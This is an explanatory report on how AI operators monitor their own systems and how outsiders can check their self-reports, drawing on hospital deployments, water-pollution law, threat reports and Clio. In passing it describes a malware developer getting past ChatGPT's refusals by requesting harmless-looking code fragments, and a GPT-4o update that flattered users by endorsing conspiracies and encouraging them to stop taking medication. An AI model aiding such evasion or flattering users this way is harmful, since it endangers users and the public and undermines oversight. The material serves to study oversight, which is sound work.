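# What AI operators can monitor and report about their own systems, and how their reports are checked

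## Why overseers depend on what operators report

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer medical questions, write software and handle customers' complaints. The companies that run them record what the systems do, but regulators, researchers and the public mostly lack those records. An overseer who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, or whether a fault has hurt anyone, usually has to start with what the company reports. Oversight of deployed AI therefore depends on what companies can measure about their own systems, what they report, and how outsiders test those reports.

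### One hospital chatbot and the people around it

Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, has added an AI assistant to the website where patients write to their doctors. When a patient has a medical question, the assistant can ask a few follow-up questions about a new symptom or a medication, then draft a fuller message. The patient can edit the draft or send the original wording instead. The assistant does not give medical advice. Vanderbilt built it on a large language model from OpenAI (software that generates text, of the kind behind ChatGPT), which it uses through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The hospital supplies its own triage rules with every question so that the follow-ups resemble those a Vanderbilt nurse would ask.

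OpenAI made the model and knows the most about how it was trained, but it does not see these conversations. Vanderbilt states that the model's provider retains no patient information. Microsoft states in its terms for models hosted this way that it runs them on its own machines and that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. If the assistant kept forgetting to ask patients about blood thinners, OpenAI would not know unless somebody at the hospital passed it on.

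Microsoft, as the cloud host, sees more. Its filters check each prompt and output for harmful content as it passes through. A second system looks for patterns of use that break Microsoft's rules, and may select a sample of a customer's exchanges for review, first by software and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Some customers can apply to have the human review and the storage it requires turned off, although Microsoft warns that detection of abuse "may be less accurate" without human review. These systems are designed to catch misuse, so they probably wouldn't flag a follow-up question that misses the medical point but breaks no rule.

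The arrangement can vary by supplier. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Learn, Anthropic runs its Claude models offered on the same cloud on infrastructure it manages, and processes the prompts itself. So how much a developer can see of its own model's use can depend on a hosting contract.

The hospital is much better placed. Vanderbilt says it tracks how patients use the assistant and whether they get answers sooner. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what a hospital can log, based on a tool at Duke University's health system. The tool, Scout, also uses OpenAI's models. It searches a patient's chart and answers staff questions with citations to the record. Over 11 months, Duke logged 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users, covering 37,002 patient records. Each log entry links one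 user and one patient record to one response and its citations. If a prompt that staff save and reuse has a defect, Duke can look up which users it may have reached.

Even these records are incomplete. Two of Duke's own datasets differ by 101 in the number of users, and nearly all of the difference comes from the early months, when Duke recorded access least systematically. Yeh and colleagues also had no complete record of incidents, meaning events in which the system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A complete log would still not have revealed every error. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only a reviewer who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. The clinicians caught it before any such summary entered a patient's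 chart.

The patient knows things that no log contains, such as what she left out of the conversation and what she did afterwards. But she sees only her own conversation, so she cannot tell a one-off error from a pattern.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may see nothing of some health software. It oversees medical devices, including some software, but Congress has excluded several kinds. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, from the Congressional Research Service, lists among them some software that makes recommendations to health professionals who can review the basis for themselves. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical device software with a patient-facing language model, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) reported. That clearance made slightly too broad a complaint published in May, in an opinion piece from Harvard's health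 law centre, that the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). An assistant that only helps a patient write a message does much less than UpDoc's product, and may well fall outside the definition of a device.

### Operators, self-reports and two kinds of harm

An *operator* is a company (or, as here, a hospital) that runs an AI system and holds its records. Vanderbilt is the operator of its assistant, and it is also a *deployer* because the assistant uses another firm's model. OpenAI is the *developer* of that model and also the operator of ChatGPT, whose logs it holds. *Self-monitoring* is an operator's measurement of its own system's use, outputs and failures, such as Vanderbilt's measurement of how patients use its assistant. A *self-report* is anything an operator tells an authority or the public based on those measurements.

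*Verification* means testing a self-report against evidence that the operator did not select or could not alter. Duke faced the need for this on a small scale when a security review of Scout found that the audit logs needed to be independently verifiable, so the team sent prompts and responses to a separate log index elsewhere in Duke. This makes it harder for the people who run Scout to change the record unnoticed, though an outsider would still be relying on Duke.

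Suppose Vanderbilt's assistant drops a patient's mention of chest pain from the draft, the patient sends it without noticing, and a nurse treats the message as routine. The log would contain what the patient typed and what the assistant wrote. This is a *traceable harm*, meaning that someone can tie it to particular outputs of one operator's system. A *diffuse harm* is spread over many people or produced by many systems together, so nobody can show that a single output or operator caused it. For example, assistants at hundreds of hospitals, together with general chatbots that patients use at home, could make every message to every doctor a little longer, leaving doctors less time for the sickest people. Each message might be accurate and polite, and Vanderbilt could search its logs without finding the harm.

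### Why regulators start with the operator's own figures

The simplest reason is that the operator has the logs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI after release and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), cites a finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Even so, each has much more information than an outsider does.

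Then there is the amount of use. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, by OpenAI's count, which KFF Health News' *Hospitals Look To Chatbots To Serve Current Patients, Attract New Ones* passes on. An inspector who read one conversation a minute for eight hours would get through 480. Keeping up with 40 million conversations would take more than 83,000 inspectors, for one subject on one product. (The 40 million is itself a self-report.)

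Privacy and commercial restrictions keep overseers from seeing much of the remaining information. Activity logs may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally share without consent, and Rao and colleagues add that privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. A regulator with legal powers can overcome some of these restrictions, but it is unlikely to want every patient's messages, and it would need a reason to request particular ones, which self-reports often provide.

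A regulator does not have to believe the reports it receives. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a "trust but verify" approach that uses the industry's expertise and sets up independent ways to check its safety claims. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, are warier of disclosure rules. They argue that such rules may demand information that is impossible to collect, and that an agency needs technical staff to work out which information matters and whether it is right. The dose error at Duke shows why such staff are needed, since an official without clinical training could have reviewed the faulty summaries and approved them.

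There is also a dispute about which company should do the reporting. Hospital and physician groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools, as Vaidya (2026) reported in October in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This seems right for testing before release, since few hospitals could match a developer's tests, but the argument is weaker after release, because a developer whose model runs on somebody else's cloud may never see the model's responses to patients.

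In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI-enabled medical devices, which does not set policy. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that monitoring after release may need to extend to the general-purpose model underneath a product. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If it does, it will depend more on the figures operators report.

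### The factory pipe and the farm field

Regulators in other fields have long relied on self-reports, and American water-pollution law is a useful model. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river from a "point source", such as a pipe, a ditch or a well. The factory measures its own discharge and files a discharge monitoring report, the standard form for "self-monitoring results" under the federal rules in eCFR's *EPA Administered Permit Programs*.

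The form works because everyone agrees on what to count. Where a permit sets its limit by weight, the daily discharge is the total mass of the pollutant released that day, and the monthly average is the sum of the daily discharges measured in the month divided by the number of days measured:

average = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Suppose a factory's permit allows a monthly average of 13 kilograms and a daily maximum of 15. The factory measures on four days and finds 10, 12, 8 and 18 kilograms. Anyone with those four numbers can calculate that the average is 48 / 4 = 12 kilograms, so the factory has met the monthly limit but exceeded the daily one.

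The government also doesn't have to rely on the factory's word alone. The Clean Water Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to require information, and states carry out inspections. The EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Electronic Reporting Rule* (2015) requires factories to file their monitoring reports electronically and states to send the EPA their own data on inspections, violations and enforcement, so regulators can compare the two. Oversight has been uneven even among permit holders. The EPA conceded in the same rule that it and the states had historically concentrated on major facilities, although smaller ones also do significant damage to water quality.

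Rain washes fertiliser off a hundred fields into the same river. A scientist can measure the total in the water, but no farmer has a pipe where an individual share could be measured. Economists have proposed charging polluters for the shared total instead. The legal definition of a point source also excludes agricultural storm water and water that drains back from irrigated land, so there is no permit and no monitoring report. The boundary is partly a legal choice. A large animal feedlot counts as a point source even though it is not a pipe, while water returning from an irrigated field does not count, even if it runs down a ditch.

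Every output of an operator's AI system passes through the operator's log, where someone can count the harms traceable to that system. No comparable record exists for the diffuse harms that many systems cause together.

### Where the comparison fails

Water law has an agreed quantity to limit and report, even though the same discharge does more damage in a brook than in a large river. AI has no such quantity, and the harm in a chatbot's answer depends heavily on who is reading. Advice to fast may be fine for most healthy people but dangerous for a reader with an eating disorder, and heavy lifting can badly hurt somebody who has had surgery. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines 15,555 real health conversations from four countries. When the researchers rescored the same responses knowing what each user had revealed earlier, the share they rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage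 points. Two operators could therefore honestly publish quite different rates for the same behaviour if one scored single conversations and the other read the user's history. Rao and colleagues found no standard set of measures that would prevent this.

AI operators' reports are also harder to check than factories' reports. An inspector can take a sample at a factory's pipe, split it and send half to another laboratory. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an inspector who repeats a patient's question and gets a sensible reply has not shown that the patient got one. The inspector has to repeat the question many times and compare the rates of bad replies, and by then the developer may have updated the model.

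Much of the harm also happens after the log ends. Vanderbilt's patients can correct a bad draft before sending it, and Duke's clinicians stopped the wrong doses before they reached a chart. With less careful readers, the same outputs could have led to injuries. If a chatbot suggests waiting a day before calling a doctor, its operator has a record of the suggestion but usually doesn't know whether the person waited or what happened next. Wider effects are even further removed from the log. Rao and colleagues left societal indicators and broad economic trends out of their study to keep it manageable, though a diffuse harm would be likely to show up there.

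Anyone reading an operator's figures has to work out what the operator could measure and report, which harms would be missing even from an honest report, and what evidence from outside the operator's control would justify believing the figures.

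## Which harms an operator can see, and which have no single source

What even an honest operator could report about most harms from AI depends on whether evidence of the harm passes through the operator's own records and whether anyone can tie the harm to one operator's outputs. These are separate questions, because an operator can have plenty of evidence about a harm it only partly caused and hardly any about a harm it caused alone.

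### Four combinations

When a user asks a hosted service for sexual images of a child, the operator has the request, the account and the reply. The request is unacceptable whatever happens next. An authority can therefore ask how many such requests the operator found and get a meaningful number, although detection software will miss some.

A biased hiring tool is easy to tie to its operator, but the operator may not have much of the evidence. Say a vendor runs a tool that screens job applications for an employer, and it passes 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. No single rejection looks odd. The vendor may have no record of which applicants were women, so it can't calculate the gap of 12 percentage points, but an employer that has this record and the screening results can. The gap wouldn't prove bias, since the men's and women's qualifications may differ.

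The effects of mass political persuasion are hard to trace to any one operator. Millions of people ask chatbots about parties and candidates, and each operator has records of its own share of those conversations. But a voter may have used three chatbots, watched the debates and argued with a sister, so no operator can show how much of a changed vote is due to its own product.

AI operators usually can't see the job losses their systems contribute to, and those losses usually have no single source. If a firm hires two fewer clerks because its staff now work faster with several AI tools, the reduced hiring isn't recorded in any of the tools' logs.

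The table applies the two questions to ten cases. An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending email. An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download.

| Case | Is the evidence in the operator's records? | Can anyone tie the harm to one operator? | Who holds the decisive evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud campaign run from a few accounts | The messages, but not the losses | Usually | The operator for the method; victims, banks and police for the money |
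| Requests for child abuse material | Yes, on a hosted service | Yes | The operator |
| Agent acting outside its task | Yes, if the operator logs every action | Usually, unless several firms' agents interact | The operator, and the owner of whatever the agent interfered with |
| Wrong medical advice | The advice, but not the injury | Yes, once somebody matches the conversation to the medical record | The hospital and the patient |
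| Biased hiring tool | The scores, but often not the applicants' sex or ethnicity | Yes | The employer, or a regulator able to compare groups |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | The conversations, but not the rest of the user's life | Sometimes | The user, the family and clinicians |
| Mass political persuasion | In pieces, across many operators | Rarely | Researchers who study voters |
| Loss of skills | Hardly any | Rarely | Schools and employers that test people without the tool |
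| Job losses | No | Rarely | Employers and national statistics offices |
| Misuse of a downloaded open-weight model | No | Sometimes to a model, but not to a company running it | Whoever ran the model, and investigators who seize the machine |

The row a case belongs in can depend on its details. Political persuasion, for example, is much easier to trace when a few accounts are behind it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. The people running it used ChatGPT to write social media posts, write code that automated logins to several platforms, and polish their own work reports. OpenAI could read about the campaign in those prompts, whereas ordinary conversations about politics contain no such direct evidence.

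### An output in the log, an outcome somewhere else

If a chatbot tells a man with appendicitis to take a painkiller and wait until morning, and his appendix ruptures, the operator has a log of the advice and the hospital has a record of the rupture. The surgeon won't know about the chatbot unless somebody asks the man why he waited, so someone such as the patient, a court or a researcher has to put the two records together.

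Fraud has the same gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men and then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take at the end. OpenAI says the scheme was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but later explains that its main evidence was what the scammers typed, and that it couldn't verify their claims. The money moved through bank transfers and digital wallets, so the banks and wallet companies are much better placed to count it. The FBI had already issued a public warning about another scheme in the report, in which scammers posed as lawyers who recover stolen money.

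An operator sometimes has the whole output and still can't tell that it is harmful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose openly malicious requests were refused. The developer then asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The logs alone might have looked like an ordinary programmer's, but OpenAI connected the accounts with criminal groups because it saw their owners posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel.

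The person harmed by an AI system may never have used it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. In one, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates from ordinary photographs, and the pictures spread through messaging groups. A complaints button inside the app would not have helped the girls, because they were not the ones using it.

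In another of their cases, a fourteen-year-old boy had a relationship with a companion chatbot for several months before he died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that every message in such a conversation can stay below a safety threshold. An operator that scores messages one at a time could therefore have the entire conversation on record and still miss the danger. Their collection includes only events that became public, so it probably contains very few cases of children who only grew lonelier.

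### Why attribution fails

Several systems may contribute to one harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of one company that supplies training data, another that trains a model, a third that adapts it and a fourth that deploys it, before a user does damage with it. Proving each party's share is difficult under existing law. Under one remedy in the paper, courts would presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, and the company could argue otherwise. The paper also cites a vaccine injury fund, where about 60% of awards come from settlements, with no official finding that a vaccine was to blame. A fund like that can compensate people who could never prove their case, but an overseer can't learn from it which system to fix.

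Agents make it harder to trace a harm to its source. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), investigators may fail to find the cause because the record is incomplete or fragmented, or because the record is complete but they can't identify the decisive step. Better record-keeping can help with both problems, but not when the harm came from many individually reasonable actions and there was no decisive step. For example, ten retailers' purchasing agents might each order a little extra because supplies look tight, and together cause a shortage. Even with perfect logs from all ten, an investigator could attribute the shortage only to the ten together.

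Outsiders often lack the operator's logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Even people who read the same account of an incident can disagree about what went wrong. When two members of Jiao's team independently classified a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want more than 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

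Delay also makes it harder to trace a harm to its source. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write that the case is hard to enter in their public catalogue of AI failures because it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process and when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. An operator may replace a model several times over such a period, leaving investigators with several possible sources of the harm.

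*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that some harms build up across interactions without crossing a detectable threshold. It proposes that systems continuously trace where each contribution came from and act on that information in real time. This could work for an agent that drifts from its instructions over a week, but it would do little for someone who forgets how to write a difficult letter after using four different chatbots over five years.

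Some effects are too small to see in any one person. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube's recommendation system showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. They find it unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm, but they see a considerable danger to society.

Small losses of money can be just as elusive. Kolt, a legal scholar, considers AI tools that write code with security flaws. The people who use the finished software bear most of the damage, even though they never used the coding tool. If a flaw costs five million users two dollars each, the total loss is $10 million, but few would sue over two dollars. Those who did would have to show that the tool's developer was responsible, even though the programmer perhaps should have checked the code. Kolt compares the harm to carbon emissions, since the producer bears little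 of the harm.

Finally, nobody may know what would have happened without AI. Paeth and colleagues treat an AI system as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred but for its behaviour, and they accept that this sometimes cannot be determined. In a case OpenAI found, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. If ChatGPT had written the plan, the log would have looked like proof that the model made the campaign possible.

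The size of an effect is uncertain for the same reason. In a Russian-linked operation, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It concluded that the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI. Counting the generated posts would not have shown how many people the campaign reached.

### What NIST AI 800-4 covers

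The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, sets out what people who monitor AI systems think they can and can't track. The team began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories. In April and May 2025 it held three workshops on gaps, barriers and open questions. One had 33 federal specialists, one had 26 outside experts, and one had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250.) The team added papers that participants suggested or that it found by following citations, which brought the collection to 87. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The report records expert opinion and doesn't measure how well anyone's monitoring works.

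It divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service and its infrastructure keep running consistently
- human factors, which include the quality of outputs and how people interact with the system
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts, including whether the system promotes "human flourishing"

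Most of the harms an operator can see fit into the first five categories. Wrong medical advice would fall under functionality or human factors, and a fraud campaign under security. Job losses and the loss of skills would have to go under large-scale impacts, where Rao and colleagues found no settled measures of benefit to people. They also found that incident logs fail to capture large-scale impacts, drawing on a question Paeth and colleagues had raised about harms that are spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in each of them. Such harms may not involve a specific event that a log could record.

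The report is limited to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which fits awkwardly with a category about human flourishing. An operator could conscientiously follow all six categories and still have nothing to report about employment.

People outside the company can report some harms that the company cannot detect itself. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, write that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, and that finding them then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Human reports also matter for technical faults. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. But people can only report problems they notice, and gradual harms are harder to notice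 than outages. For example, a student whose arithmetic is slowly getting worse may not notice until an exam.

Sidhu and colleagues also leave open how to count a harm that one model causes across many people or many deployments. It might count as one incident or ten thousand, and an operator's annual total would depend on which.

### Downloaded models

A participant in the NIST workshops said that "open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Once somebody runs a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer doesn't receive the prompts or outputs. A person misusing the model can delete any logs or never create them. But if a cloud company hosts the same model for customers, that company is an operator and can keep records.

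Letting people download a model can therefore reverse the answers in the table. Requests for child abuse material are among the easiest harms to trace on a hosted service. Another workshop participant pointed out that people can adapt a model to produce this material after its release, and said that many organisations do not monitor for this. A developer could truthfully report that it found no such requests on its own service while other people were producing the material with a downloaded copy of its model.

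The Takaichi case is a rare example of an operator seeing this kind of use. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local machines. OpenAI learned of the local models only through these requests. It also found cartoons of Takaichi online that its own models did not appear to have produced. The account that posted some of them had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI's report does not identify the model that made them.

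### One campaign, several companies' models

A harm can also become easier to trace when operators compare records. A covert campaign against a politician might get its comments from one company's model, its cartoons from another's and its posting software from a third's. Each operator sees only a fragment, which could have come from a marketing agency. If the three find the same hashtag and email address in their records, they can recognise a single campaign and work out which model produced each part.

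Something close to this happened with "A2Z", OpenAI's name for an influence operation it shut down in 2024. After Anthropic exposed another operation in 2025, OpenAI realised that the same actor was behind both, and credited Anthropic's detailed public report with making the connection possible. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this to suggest that the actor was using both companies' tools, though the dates would also fit an actor that moved to Claude after OpenAI closed its accounts. Either way, the companies learned that they had shared a customer.

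Security firms' findings can also help an operator identify misuse. OpenAI matched some ChatGPT accounts to a Chinese-language phishing group that two such firms had described. In at least one case, an email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing emails. The accounts' prompts included polite messages to academics and routine programming questions, which look harmless on their own.

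If the companies pool their logs, they can see which model wrote which comment. But the comments may have worked only because of the cartoons, and the logs don't show how much each contributed to the effect. The pooled logs also contain nothing from a model running on a private machine.

Arrangements for pooling information are also narrow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, restricts its scheme to member firms, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The scheme covers flaws in models, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. A propagandist who pays for an ordinary account and asks for ordinary-looking comments may not fit that definition, although the Forum has helped notify researchers at other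 firms about OpenAI's threat reports.

Competition law may discourage wider sharing. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, expects antitrust law to hamper AI companies that cooperate against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), even though American authorities said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Companies that want to share information about suspicious customers could well have similar worries.

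Operators would learn little about job losses by pooling their logs. If a firm used AI instead of hiring two clerks, the combined logs of ten operators would still contain no record of the jobs lost.

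## How operators measure their own systems

Even when harm shows up clearly in an operator's logs, people at the company have to make several decisions before they can calculate a harm rate. They decide what to log, how long to keep it, which software will search it, which conversations a person will read and how to add up the results. Most of these decisions cost money or reduce privacy, and any of them can change the published figure.

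### What to log and how long to keep it

To investigate a bad answer, an operator needs at least the prompt, the reply, the time, the account and the model version. Without the version, the operator can't tell whether a rise in bad answers followed an update. Operators need longer records for agents. Sidhu and colleagues propose that operators log an agent's actions and any change in its task or permissions, and keep company records of the safeguards in place and how staff approved changes. The agent logs may be scattered, because an agent's work can run on many servers that each keep their own log. Rao and colleagues list this fragmentation as a barrier to monitoring.

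Keeping the full text of conversations is intrusive, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs. An operator could delete the text and store only a detector's result for each conversation. That would protect users much better, but the operator could never run an improved detector on the old conversations. If the rate of detected problems rose after the operator switched detectors, it wouldn't know whether the problem had grown or the new detector was better at finding it.

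Short storage periods also limit what an operator can detect. If an operator deletes conversations after 30 days and a user becomes dependent on its chatbot over six months, the log never covers more than about a sixth of that period. Storing conversations for longer would help, but it would also expose more data to theft. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Some business customers avoid this risk by signing agreements under which the operator retains nothing.

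### Automatic detectors

No company could pay people to read every prompt and reply, so software searches them first. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of this software. Filters and fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as "self-harm") check prompts and replies as they pass through. Slower, more expensive classifiers then re-examine whatever the first layer flagged. Other software periodically searches the accumulated logs for failures that the fast checks may miss.

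A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. Tuning a detector to raise one usually lowers the other. When nearly all conversations are harmless, even a small loss of specificity produces many false alarms. On 10 million harmless conversations a day, a detector with a specificity of 99.9% raises 10,000 false alarms. If each takes a minute to review, the operator would need about 21 full-time reviewers for the false alarms alone.

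Low sensitivity is harder to notice because a missed case produces no alert. OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages, or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A detector that reads a user's whole history should catch more of these signs than one that scores single messages, but it costs more to run and may process months of private conversations.

Companies' public documents often don't make clear which of these checks they run. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies. Six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five were ambiguous or gave no operational detail. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described a way to trace outputs downstream. The companies may well do more than they publish.

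### Which conversations people read

Human reviewers usually start with the flagged conversations. This shows the operator how many flags were right and which accounts to act on, but not what the detector missed. To find missed cases, reviewers also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which must be very large when the problem is rare.

If 0.15% of conversations contain a problem, a random sample of 1,000 will include one or two of them. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, the operator would need to sample about 256,000 conversations. A single reviewer reading one a minute would need more than 530 working days. The operator can avoid a lot of this work by sampling more heavily from conversations that a detector scored as suspicious and then weighting the results to match the real mix, but it still has to read some of the conversations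 that looked fine.

Reading conversations has other drawbacks. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) points out that the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. It is also the most direct intrusion on users' privacy. Anthropic, where the *Clio* researchers work, lets only a small number of designated staff read conversations flagged for breaking its rules.

### What complaints add

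User complaints can expose a problem that nobody built a detector for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the company noticed because enough people posted about the same problem. A flaw that affects only a few users, or that doesn't make a funny or shocking post, is much less likely to be noticed this way.

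Under one proposal, people would report bad experiences with a particular AI product to a permanent system, whose administrator would look for patterns. The administrator could be the developer, a hospital that uses the product or an outside body. One bad experience may be a fluke, but an unusual number of similar ones would justify an investigation. The United States already collects reports of vaccine side effects on this principle.

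Complaints are a poor way to count harm because people complain about some problems more often than others. Suppose one in 50 affected users complains about a rude answer, but only one in 5,000 complains about subtly wrong tax advice, since most never discover the mistake. A hundred complaints of each kind would represent 5,000 rude answers and 500,000 wrong ones. Asking users directly doesn't solve this. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

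### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to find uses and problems that nobody had thought to look for, without having staff read the conversations. It works in steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts them with k-means, a standard method that assigns each answer to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
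3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance down to specific tasks. An analyst sees each group's title, description and size. A message about a rash after a new medicine might be one of thousands in a group on side effects, and the analyst could not open it.

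Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, analyzing one conversation from each of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every day would cost about $19,500 a day. They tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) extracted private medical details from synthetic chats in a local copy of Clio, so Clio's privacy layers reduce the risk but don't remove it.

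Anthropic removes some of those privacy layers for safety work. It keeps small groups of conversations and skips the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one such run, Clio found a large group of conversations in which users of many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

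Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its other detectors. It had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where the scores and the detectors' flags disagreed. The detectors had flagged harmless talk about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group involving unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. This comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it wouldn't reveal kinds of harm that both Claude and the detectors miss.

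Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intended, especially if the user spreads a harmful project over several companies' models. They say it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also doesn't observe what people do after a conversation, and it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Clio is also unreliable for measuring how common a harm is. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use it to study their own questions, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the results depended on how a question was worded. If a question is badly worded, Clio can sort conversations into misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations themselves.

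Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance to those researchers, also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Claude tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. The tests behind Clio's published accuracy covered the topics of conversations but not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence, the share of conversations, users or actions in which a problem occurs.

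### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A classifier's count needs correcting too. The share of conversations it flags includes some false alarms and leaves out some real cases. Write *p* for the true prevalence. The classifier flags a fraction of the real cases equal to its sensitivity, and a fraction of the harmless ones equal to one minus its specificity, so:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

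Solving for *p* gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for screening tests:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, or 0.5%. The true prevalence is then (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.997 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.797, or about 0.25%. So there were about 2,500 real cases, and the detector caught about 2,000 of them. The other 3,000 or so flags were false alarms.

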